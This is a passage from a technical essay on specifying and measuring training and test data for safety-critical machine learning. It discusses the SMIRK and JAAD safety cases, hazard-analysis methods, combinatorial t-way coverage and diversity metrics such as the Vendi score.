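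The last gap matches a weakness in the model they trained on JAAD. Its miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm rates, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Small figures are usually distant pedestrians, whom the car has to see in time to stop. This result shows where more data would be most useful, though it doesn't prove that the missing images caused the misses, since small objects are harder to detect anyway.

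They concluded that JAAD is not sufficient for this car. An engineer who had asked only whether the dataset was varied could easily have accepted it.

### SMIRK, where the engineers made the data

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and works only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The safety case follows AMLAS and borrows many requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues.

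In a hazard workshop, the team identified two risks. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls *ghost braking*. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case, while the driver has almost no chance to correct ghost braking. The system requirement that SMIRK brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent covers both missed pedestrians ("if") and ghost braking ("only if").

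The system uses radar to detect an object on a collision course and a camera model to classify whether it is a pedestrian. A second model, the "safety cage", rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The ODD is deliberately small: a straight rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the team wrote twenty data requirements. The table links some of them to the risks.

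| Risk | What the model must do | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing someone far away | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy | Pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Missing someone because of their build, such as a child | Identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size" | "All types of pedestrians" in the ODD |
| Missing someone because of how they are moving | Identify pedestrians in any upright pose | Speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, seen from all angles |
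| Missing someone who is partly out of view | Perform as required throughout the ODD | Different levels of occlusion |
| Ghost braking | Reject objects unlike the training data | Other objects that may appear in the ODD |

The team also drew up a *traceability matrix*, a grid with the model requirements down the side and the data requirements along the top. A cross means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the model requirement, but it doesn't show whether the data are enough. An empty column would reveal data that nobody has a reason to collect, and an empty row a model requirement with no data to support it.

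The images came from a simulator, so scripts could place eight human characters at chosen distances, angles and speeds, with 616 scenarios for each character. The validation record charts distances, positions in the picture and box shapes. Borg and colleagues conclude from the variety of box shapes that the data cover the required range of speeds. But the scripts use only speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so the data include no stationary pedestrians. The requirement includes them, and such systems are known to have difficulty with a stationary person on the road. SMIRK did brake for stationary pedestrians in later system tests, but a direct check of the speeds would have found the gap in the data.

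To keep the data sets independent, they used each character in only one of them. The development data contain two men and one woman, all in casual or office clothes. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. The model therefore never trained on a child, even though the dataset as a whole contains every type of pedestrian.

This choice had a surprising effect. On the verification data, the camera model alone missed the construction worker in 54 of about 69,000 images. Switching on the safety cage raised that number to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The cage rejects whatever doesn't look like its training data, and a plausible explanation is that this data included no one in a construction worker's clothes. The system still missed only 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, below its limit of 7%, but that overall figure doesn't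 show that the cage, a measure against ghost braking, made the system miss the construction worker far more often.

Even without the cage, the model was weak at detecting pedestrians who were entering or leaving the picture. It missed them in 165 of 1,031 images. These are probably all of its close-range misses, which also total 165. The matrix links the broader requirement to identify pedestrians to the data requirement about occlusion, but it links the limit on missed pedestrians to only one data requirement, which is a different one. A team improving SMIRK would learn more from these 165 misses than from another thousand images of people in the middle of the road.

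### Finding the conditions that are missing

If nobody thinks of a condition, the dataset won't cover it. Engineers commonly use four safety analysis methods to search for such conditions, each with a different starting point. The examples below are for the road-scene classifier.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each property of a system and applies guide words to it, such as "more", "less" and "other than". Applying "less" to a pedestrian's distance might lead someone to imagine a person stepping out from between parked vans, so close that the camera captures only a head and shoulders. If every pedestrian in the dataset is fully visible, the team has found a gap similar to the one in SMIRK.

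With a fault tree, engineers start from the bad outcome and work backwards through its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". They might find that the classifier misses a pedestrian when she wears a dark coat *and* the wet road reflects headlights. The dataset may have plenty of dark coats and wet roads but no dark coats on wet roads. Each "and" in the tree therefore suggests a combination to look for in the data.

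Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. For example, a scratched camera lens scatters light, which blurs pedestrians in the image. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest FMEA as a source for their requirement on system failures, which JAAD didn't meet. FMEA is less helpful when every part is working properly but the scene is difficult.

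System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. For each command, such as "brake", analysts ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Braking for no reason on a fast road is dangerous, and one possible cause is that the system mistakes a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. The dataset therefore needs images that show photographs of people, labelled as containing no pedestrian. Analysts who considered only missed pedestrians would probably not have collected these images.

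None of these methods determines how many images to collect, and all of them depend on what the participants can imagine. They do provide a reason for each new condition, which the team can put in the justification report.

### Requirements that are easy to check

The example requirements in the 2025 Qualcomm case study by Abbaspour and colleagues cover the number of images, the annotation and the limits on occlusion. A program or a careful reviewer can verify all of these, which is an advantage over requiring data to be "sufficiently representative".

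Only a little of this concerns diversity. A large, perfectly labelled dataset can still consist entirely of images taken on sunny afternoons, so requirements for image count and correct annotation don't make the data diverse. Occlusion is one way images vary, but a maximum, such as "no object more than half hidden", makes the data less varied because it removes the difficult images. To support diversity, the requirement would have to specify images at several levels of occlusion, as SMIRK's does.

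A required image count is more useful when it comes with a condition and a minimum number of separate places. "At least 400 images of pedestrians in night rain, from at least 40 streets" is as easy to check as "at least 400 images" and much harder to satisfy with the wrong data. The numbers would still need a justification.

### Should the data match real use or the risks?

Engineers can agree on the list of conditions and still disagree about how many images each needs. The Dataset Definition Standard, proposed in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, calls for operating conditions to be represented as they occur in use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) adapts the car-safety standard ISO 26262 to machine learning and calls for higher-risk inputs to be better represented, so that the model makes fewer errors on them.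 AIST describes the same conflict as one between uniformity and coverage.

Suppose a team is limited to 10,000 images for the road-scene classifier. The table uses invented figures for how often each condition occurs and how dangerous a mile of driving in it is compared with a clear day. Salay and Czarnecki give no formula, so the last column uses a simple one that allocates images in proportion to the product of the two figures.

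| Condition | Share of driving | Relative danger per mile | Images in proportion to use | Images weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 65% | 1 | 6,500 | 3,250 |
| Day, rain | 10% | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day, fog | 2% | 5 | 200 | 500 |
| Night, clear | 20% | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Night, rain | 2% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Night, fog | 1% | 25 | 100 | 1,250 |

The second approach provides ten times as many images of night rain. If one scene in ten has a pedestrian, that means about 200 pedestrians in night rain instead of 20.

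The choice also changes the score. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of images in night rain and night fog and on 1% of all the others. It scores 98.4% on the proportional set and 92.8% on the risk-weighted set. The lower score makes the problem easier to notice, and the team can recover the higher one by reweighting the results by the real shares of driving. This reweighting works only if the team knows those shares and the images within each condition are typical of it.

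The risk-weighted approach is usually better for a test set because the team can still calculate the overall figure, but it can't learn about night rain from images it never collected. The argument for real proportions is strongest when nobody knows how common the conditions are or which are dangerous. A random sample of real driving doesn't depend on the team's list, so it can include conditions the list left out.

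Separate datasets resolve most of the conflict. The team can test on a random sample to estimate overall accuracy and on a second set full of difficult cases to examine the identified risks. Paterson and colleagues support the second kind, saying that verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent realistic cases likely to cause problems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is hard to reconcile with AMLAS's own data argument, in which all three datasets are supposed to meet the same data requirements. A team following the method should write separate requirements for the verification data and explain the difference.

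Requirements for training data are harder to set than those for test data, because the model learns from the proportions in its training data. If nearly every training image of night rain contains a pedestrian, the model may learn to detect pedestrians whenever it rains at night, and the car will brake when no one is there. When the team adds images to address one risk, it therefore needs to include enough empty roads to avoid creating another. Separate test sets will reveal the problem, but the team still has to choose one mixture for training.

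Even a team that has decided to weight by risk has to choose a measure of risk. Borg and colleagues compared SMIRK's characters with Swedish statistics on pedestrians hit by vehicles. Children and young people under 20 make up 23% of the population, 27% of those in accidents and 12% of those killed. For men over 20, the figures are 39%, 31% and 57%. The team chose to resemble the deaths, then added women to reduce possible gender bias, and arrived at 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women. If they had weighted by accidents instead, they would have wanted more than twice as many children. Both choices are reasonable, and the safety case should record which one the team made and why. (These percentages also describe the whole dataset, while the development data have no children at all.)

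### Why the requirements are hard to write

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners in the automotive and telecommunications industries for *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*. They identified 17 challenges in specifying training data and runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use. The published safety cases show in detail how such requirements can go wrong.

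People use machine learning where they can't fully define a concept, which makes data requirements hard to specify. Salay and Czarnecki use "pedestrian" as an example. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair doesn't fit that description. Requiring "all types of pedestrians" still leaves somebody to list the types. SMIRK's team took its list from the simulator's catalogue of characters, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man.

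The wording of a requirement can also make it hard to verify. Gauerhof and colleagues ask for a "sufficient range" of weather, distances and pedestrians, and two engineers could disagree about whether a dataset has one. Borg and colleagues deliberately removed "sufficient" and wrote "all" or "complete" in several places. No dataset can meet this stricter wording by showing a pedestrian from all angles, and their scripts used seven crossing angles plus movement towards and away from the car. A better requirement would list the seven angles and explain why the gaps between them are small enough.

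Some data are too dangerous to collect, such as photographs of a child in the path of a fast car. Hawkins and colleagues allow such gaps if the validation results justify them, and they accept simulated images where real ones are impossible. But SMIRK's team found that simulation particularly weakened their examples of things that are *not* pedestrians, which were plain spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Rejecting these shapes is little evidence that a system won't mistake a deer or a person on a poster for a pedestrian.

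Measurements can also fail to match the risk. SMIRK limits false positives to prevent ghost braking, which is braking when nothing is in the way. But its team also counted a detection as false if the model's box overlapped too little with the correct box around a real pedestrian. With the safety cage on, SMIRK rejected all the geometric shapes, yet 533 false positives remained in the verification data. Of these, 507 were poorly fitting boxes around real children more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the limit covers. The team found this pattern by breaking the results down by pedestrian type and distance. Someone who saw only the total might have collected more images of geometric shapes instead.

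## How is coverage of listed conditions measured?

Once a team has listed its dimensions of variation and divided each into levels, it measures coverage mostly by counting. Each combination of levels is a cell in a grid, and the score is the share of cells that contain at least one item. The score depends heavily on how the team chooses those dimensions and levels, and a bad choice can make a poor dataset look complete.

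### A grid for road signs

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They list three other dimensions: seven times of day, from early morning to night; seven kinds of weather (clear, and light and heavy versions of rain, fog and snow); and eight levels of occlusion, from 0% to 70% of the sign hidden. The number of combinations is

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856.$$

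A program can compare this grid with the dataset's labels and find, for instance, that there is no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps like this, but the team still has to justify them, which is a lot of work if thousands of cells are empty. Extra dimensions add to this work because they multiply the number of cells. Including three levels of sign damage would bring the total to 50,568 combinations.

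### Cutting a continuous quantity into bands

Occlusion varies continuously, so the team has to divide it into bands before measuring coverage. Hawkins and colleagues ask for an argument for the chosen bands, because the choice can change the coverage score for the same images.

Suppose every sign in a dataset is 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% hidden. The dataset covers four levels of the eight-level scale, or 50%. If the team instead uses two bands, "fully visible" and "partly hidden", the same images cover 100%. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same bands.

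A band should be narrow enough for the model to perform about equally well throughout it. If a classifier starts to fail when half the sign is hidden, a single band for signs that are 10% to 70% hidden mixes easy images with hard ones, and it can count as covered even if it contains only easy ones. The team may not know where performance changes until it tests the model, and would then have to redraw the bands and recalculate the score.

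The labels can also fail to capture what makes an image difficult. A British evening is light in June and dark in December, so a team that took its photographs in summer could fill all the "evening" cells without any dark images. Measuring the ambient light avoids this. The weather list allows only one kind of weather per image, so there is no cell for rain and fog together. Paterson and colleagues solved this problem in their stop-sign example by making rain and fog separate dimensions.

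*Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms for finding gaps in continuous data. Most work on combinations, however, assumes that someone has already divided continuous values into bands.

### Covering pairs and triples

Engineers can avoid most of the 16,856 combinations by requiring only the smaller combinations within them. *t-way coverage* is the share of all combinations of values of any $t$ dimensions that appear in a dataset. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

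$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of valid $t$-way combinations and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the dataset $D$. For the road signs, $t = 2$ gives these pairs:

| Two dimensions | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Sign and time | 43 × 7 = 301 |
| Sign and weather | 43 × 7 = 301 |
| Sign and occlusion | 43 × 8 = 344 |
| Time and weather | 7 × 7 = 49 |
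| Time and occlusion | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Weather and occlusion | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Total | 1,107 |

The same method gives $2{,}107 + 2{,}408 + 2{,}408 + 392 = 7{,}315$ triples.

One image covers six pairs, since it has a sign, a time, a weather and an occlusion level. But it covers only one of the 344 pairs of sign and occlusion level, so covering all the pairs takes at least 344 images, and 344 are enough. If the signs $s$ are numbered from 0 to 42, the occlusion levels $o$ from 0 to 7, and the times and weathers from 0 to 6, we can take one image of each sign at each level, with time $(s + o) \bmod 7$ and weather $(s + 2o) \bmod 7$, where "mod 7" means the remainder after dividing by 7. These images cover every pair at least once with about 2% of all combinations. Covering all the triples takes at least 2,408 images, or one-seventh of all combinations.

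Software testers call such a set of tests a *covering array*. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, note that its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, provided that $t$ and the number of levels stay the same. A software tester can type in the required values, but a photographer may have to wait a long time for heavy snow in the early morning beside the right sign, and some of the required photographs may be unavailable.

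*Tev* (2026) applies pairwise coverage to the simulated tasks used for training AI agents. Its developers label each task environment on 19 dimensions and repeatedly add the environment that covers the most pairs not yet covered. This prevents "template locking", in which the data are balanced on each dimension separately but contain only a few fixed combinations. The dataset in which all the pedestrians appeared in daylight and all the empty roads at night had the same fault.

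### How many conditions does it take to cause a failure?

Pairwise coverage is useful only if failures depend on pairs. For conventional software, there is good evidence that most failures depend on very few conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this from 1999 to 2004. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters caused most of the failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A test set that covers every pair would expose this two-parameter fault.

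Some faults appear only when more than two conditions occur together. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes a NIST review of 15 years of medical-device recalls, which found an error that required four simultaneous conditions, including that 31 days had elapsed. In other studies it cites, pairwise tests could identify between 50% and 97% of faults. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that none of the failures in thousands of reports involved more than six interacting variables. NIST therefore recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, though it doesn't guarantee that this will find every defect.

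It is doubtful that this finding carries over to learned models. A conventional program fails at altitude 0 because a particular line of code handles that case wrongly, and it will usually fail there every time. An image classifier has no such line. Its accuracy might fall from 95% to 80% in rain, so one correct answer in a rainy cell is little evidence about the next image from that cell. (How many cases each cell needs is a separate statistical question.)

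How often a combination appears also matters during training. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single test can reveal a software fault, but a single training example may be too little to influence a model. In a pilot study with several classical machine-learning algorithms on one public dataset, they varied how unevenly the combinations appeared. Unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data didn't always remove the effect. A score that counts only whether a combination is present doesn't measure this unevenness.

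The arguments for using small $t$ with learned models are mostly practical or taken from software testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites the software result. Cody and colleagues chose pairs because two of their dimensions already appeared in most of the larger combinations. An assessor cannot learn from either reason how many conditions it takes to make a model fail. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) draw attention to accidents involving several conditions, such as one in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against its background.

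The number of conditions in an identified risk sets a minimum for $t$. The risk that the classifier misses a pedestrian at night in the rain involves three conditions. A dataset can cover every pair of them with pedestrians on dry nights, pedestrians in daytime rain, and empty roads on rainy nights, yet contain no test of all three together. A team that relies on $t$-way coverage should therefore set $t$ to at least three here, or add the three-way combination by hand. For the chatbot that gives out a poison recipe in Portuguese, covering pairs of language and type of harm would be enough to include the risk.

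### Comparing the training data with the data in use

Ordinary coverage compares a dataset with a list. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that compares two datasets with each other, *set-difference combinatorial coverage*:

$$SDCC^t(B, A) = \frac{|B^t \setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}.$$

The numerator counts the $t$-way combinations that appear in $B$ but not in $A$. If $A$ is the training data and $B$ the test data, a high score means poor coverage, despite the metric's name. A score of 0 means that the training data contains every combination in the test data, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

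Suppose the road-scene classifier's training images show daytime in clear weather, rain and fog, but only clear nights. Images recorded in use contain those four combinations and also rain at night. One of the five combinations in use is missing from training, so the score is 0.2. If the datasets are swapped, the score is 0, because every combination in training also occurs in use. Anyone quoting the score therefore has to state which dataset was checked for combinations missing from the other.

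Set difference needs a list of the dimensions but not of every possible combination, so it can be used when nobody is sure which combinations are possible. If the recordings from use come from one dry month, set difference won't show that the training data lack rain.

### Does the score predict mistakes?

Cody and colleagues tested this by training a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then evaluating it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four dimensions: which digit it shows, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is on average, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map produced by another neural network.

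| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from upright digits | Upright pairs missing from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The last column rises steadily as accuracy falls, and Cody and colleagues take this as proof that coverage correlates with error. But a safety engineer would normally want the third column, which shows how much of the test is new to the model. That figure is 7% both when the network is 95% accurate and when it is 20% accurate. The last column's correlation with error also comes from only six rotations of one dataset. The measure's usefulness depended on the choice of dimensions. The correlation disappeared in early experiments that left out the map regions, because the loop and darkness dimensions barely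 change when a digit is rotated.

A better comparison keeps the rotation fixed. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the covered images, whose pairs all appeared among the upright digits, and on 18% of those with at least one new pair. The corresponding figures were 96% and 81% at 15 degrees, and 21% and 9% at 90 degrees. Images with new pairs were therefore harder, but coverage doesn't show that the network will classify an image correctly, since it got about half of the covered images wrong at 45 degrees.

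They also compared a network trained on digits at 15 degrees with one trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. In a test on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the number of images with uncovered pairs fell from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second network had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000 and had trained on one of the three test angles. The test also seems to have used every available image at 30 degrees, including 4,000 from the second network's training set.

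Experiments on aerial and satellite images are closer to real use. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images didn't do worse on the southern ones. The northern data covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern data did of the northern pairs. This fits the result, but the comparison involves only two regions.

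The most careful design they describe removes one combination at a time. Researchers build a test set that contains every combination, then train a new model on data that lacks one of them, keeping the amount of data and the training method the same. They compare the model's results on test images with and without the missing combination. For aircraft in satellite images, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. Season affected only how many aircraft it found, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. A team can use these results to decide which dimensions to include in the grid, but the method requires training a new model for each combination. For the road signs, testing just the pairs would mean training 1,107 models.

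Results conflict on whether coverage helps in choosing new training images. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few images selected by set difference improved accuracy more than adding the same number at random. When Cody and colleagues mixed images with uncovered pairs into a random sample of rotated digits, accuracy fell. They suggest these images may be edge cases, which do little for average performance. The measure's usefulness depends heavily on the dataset. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) tries to reduce this dependence.

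### Impossible and rare combinations

Some cells are empty because nothing could fill them. In the digit experiment, a 1 never has a closed loop, so a dataset without looped 1s has no gap there. This is why the formula for $t$-way coverage counts only valid combinations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) similarly distinguishes the full number of combinations from a smaller "effective" number, which remains after allowing for physical limits and merging conditions that make no difference. For example, if software can correct for a wearable sensor's orientation, a team may not need a separate cell for each orientation.

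Every excluded cell raises the score, though, so each exclusion needs a reason that someone else can check. Lanus and Freeman illustrate coverage with a dataset of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, which contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of features. One of the two missing pairs is an animal that has hair but doesn't bear live young. The platypus fits that description, but someone who forgot about it could wrongly exclude the pair as impossible.

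Leaving a condition off the list has the same effect as calling it impossible. If a road-sign dataset includes every condition except snow, it covers 991 of the 1,107 pairs, or 90%. Without light and heavy snow on the list, the same dataset scores 100%.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) found that the images in RailSem19, a public dataset of views from trains and trams, contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a score of 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog.

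Rare combinations are harder to handle than impossible ones because they can still kill someone. A coverage tool can identify which missing combination would raise the score most, but Sahu and Carlan warn that this may be a combination such as sunshine, snow and a rainbow. They would filter the results by how likely each combination is and how difficult it would be to collect. A safety team should also weigh the possible harm. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a car driving on ice with its high beam on, on a foggy, rainy day, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. Covering every pair or triple of conditions would not require this combination, so the team has to add it to the verification data deliberately.

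### Does a synthetic image fill a gap?

If a team can't photograph a combination of conditions, it can simulate one or alter an existing photograph. Sahu and Carlan added two conditions missing from the original test data, and both appear to matter. When they added artificial fog to all the railway test images, the model's score for marking out objects such as tracks, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the correct ones, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a second test, on German traffic signs, artificial snow raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.3% to 32.6%.

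However, these results depend on how closely the artificial weather resembles real weather. Sahu and Carlan also altered traffic-sign images to trigger patterns of activity inside the network that the original test set had never triggered. The altered images covered every pair of those patterns, and the model missed 98.3% of the stop signs, but a driver may never see anything like these images. Sahu and Carlan used synthetic data because collecting real data was too laborious, and they leave open whether synthetic data can replace real test data.

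Whether altered or simulated data count as coverage probably depends on the condition. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of rotating chest X-rays by up to 15 degrees to test a cancer classifier that must tolerate rotation. The rotated image is almost the same as one from a tilted patient, so it is reasonable to count that condition as covered. A uniform grey haze added to a photograph is a poorer substitute for fog, because real fog scatters headlights and hides distant objects more than near ones. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they don't matter for safety. The simulator may also need its own safety assessment.

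Failures on synthetic images are often more useful than successes. If a model fails on images with artificial fog, the team has a reason to collect real foggy images. Success is evidence of safety in real fog only if the artificial fog is realistic, which is uncertain. The team can check how realistic it is by collecting a few real foggy images and seeing whether the model makes similar mistakes on both kinds.

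Until the team has done that, it should report two coverage scores. If real images cover 900 of the 1,107 road-sign pairs and synthetic images cover the rest, coverage is 81% with real images alone and 100% with both. Reporting only the 100% figure would hide the 207 pairs that nobody has tested on a real photograph.

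## How is diversity measured without a list of conditions?

Coverage scores such as t-way coverage need a list of conditions and a label on every item. A team can usually write such a list for road images. Writing one for the chatbot is harder, because people can ask for the same poison recipe in thousands of ways. The alternative is to compute diversity from how much the items differ from one another.

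Most measures of this sort start from an *embedding*, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input, with similar inputs lying close together. One common model for English sentences produces 384 numbers per sentence. A program can then compare two prompts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This saves a lot of labelling, but the score depends on the embedding model. If a model gives an English request and its Portuguese translation nearly the same numbers, its embeddings are useless for checking whether a test set varies in language.

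### Entropy, distance, overlap and volume

*Shannon entropy* still needs a label for each item. If a dataset has $k$ kinds of item and $p_i$ is the share of items of kind $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i.$$

Shannon entropy, $H$, is 0 when every item is of one kind and rises to $\ln k$ when the items are spread evenly over all $k$ kinds. Ecologists often report $e^H$ instead and interpret it as an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species scores 10, and the score falls towards 1 as one species makes up more and more of the forest.

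*Mean pairwise distance* needs no labels. It is the average distance $d$ between two items, taken over every pair in a dataset of $n$ items:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The mean distance between pairs of images is easy to understand, but it can give a less diverse dataset a higher score. Suppose that four road images differ only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two identical dark images and two identical bright ones, at opposite ends of the scale, have a mean distance of 0.67. Four images spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean distance of 0.56, even though they show four levels of brightness instead of two. The standard deviation has the same fault.

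*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* cites three properties that a diversity metric should have: monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity. Roughly, the score should rise as items move apart, a duplicate should add less than a new item, and a small change in the data should change the score only slightly. The brightness example violates uniqueness.

*Self-BLEU* compares words instead of embeddings. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how much of a text also appears in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each text $x_i$ in a dataset $X$, with all the other texts as references, and takes the average:

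$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}(x_i,\; X \setminus \{x_i\}), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_N)^{1/N}.$$

Here $r_m$ is the share of the text's $m$-word sequences that also occur in the references, and $b$ is a penalty for texts shorter than their references. A low self-BLEU means high diversity.

"How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" share five of their six words and four of their five two-word sequences. With $N = 2$, their self-BLEU is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 4/5} = 0.82$, so they look almost redundant. "How do I make a bomb?" and "Describe the construction of explosive devices" have a self-BLEU of 0, although a safety tester would call them the same request.

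*Geometric diversity* is a volume. Put the embeddings of the items in a set $S$ into a matrix $V_S$, one row per item. Then

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{\top}),$$

which is the squared volume of the box with slanted sides that has those rows as its edges. For two embeddings of length 1, it equals 1 when they are at right angles, 0.25 when the angle between them is 30 degrees, and 0 when they are identical. A single duplicate therefore makes the whole score 0, however varied the other items are. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, deal with this by deleting duplicates first. They also take the logarithm, since the determinant can be too large for a computer to store. The set cannot have more items than each embedding has numbers, or the volume is again 0.

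### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine entropy with similarity. The user first chooses a function $k$ that gives the similarity of any two items, with $k(x, x) = 1$. A program uses it to fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair, divides the matrix by $n$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction. For a suitable similarity function, such as the cosine, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the program can treat them like the shares of species in a forest:

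$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

Take 100 prompts of ten kinds, and suppose that two prompts have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 if they are not. With ten prompts of each kind, $K$ consists of ten square blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. A block of ones with $m$ rows has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $m$. After division by 100, the matrix has ten eigenvalues of 0.1, and

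$$VS = \exp(-10 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = \exp(2.303) = 10.$$

If 91 prompts are of one kind and there is one of each other kind, the eigenvalues are 0.91 and nine of 0.01:

$$VS = \exp(-0.91 \ln 0.91 - 9 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01) = \exp(0.500) \approx 1.65.$$

Both sets contain all ten kinds, so each would have a coverage score of 100%. The table compares the Vendi score with mean pairwise distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity.

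| 100 prompts | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 91 of one kind, one of each of nine others | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| Two kinds, 50 of each | 0.51 | 2 |
| Ten kinds, ten of each | 0.91 | 10 |
| Twenty kinds, five of each | 0.96 | 20 |

Doubling the number of kinds from ten to twenty doubles the Vendi score but barely changes the mean distance, which cannot exceed 1. Geometric diversity is 0 for all four sets, because prompts of the same kind count as duplicates here. Even with the duplicates deleted, geometric diversity couldn't distinguish the first set from the third, because both would contain the same ten prompts.

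The Vendi score can also reveal dimensions that vary together. In the faulty road-scene dataset described earlier, all the pedestrians appeared by day and all the empty roads by night. If two images have similarity 1 when they match in both light and content, 0.5 when they match in one, and 0 when they match in neither, that dataset has a Vendi score of 2, and one with equal numbers of all four combinations scores 2.83. The mean pairwise distance is the same for both datasets.

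*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores, each with an *order* that determines how much rare kinds count. The ordinary score has order 1. The lopsided set of 100 prompts scores 10 at order 0, which counts the kinds present, and 1.21 at order 2, which gives rare kinds less weight. Anyone who reports a Vendi score should therefore give its order as well as the similarity function.

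### Why harmless variety scores just as high

The formula does not take harm into account, so ten harmless topics also score 10. A test set with ten prompts each on cooking, gardening, football and seven other everyday topics has the same similarity matrix as a set of 100 prompts about ten kinds of serious crime.

The same happens with real text. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool, took 1,000 lines of news and replaced some of them with lines from other sources, such as scientific abstracts and YouTube, keeping the total at 1,000. The Vendi score and the mean pairwise distance rose with each new source. A diversity measure should behave this way, but none of this text would help anyone find out whether a chatbot gives out recipes for poison.

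A team can raise its Vendi score by testing serious harms less. Suppose it has 50 prompts, ten for each of five serious harms, and a score of 5. If it replaces five of the prompts for each harm, 25 in all, with five questions on each of five harmless topics, the score doubles to 10, even though half as many prompts now test each harm.

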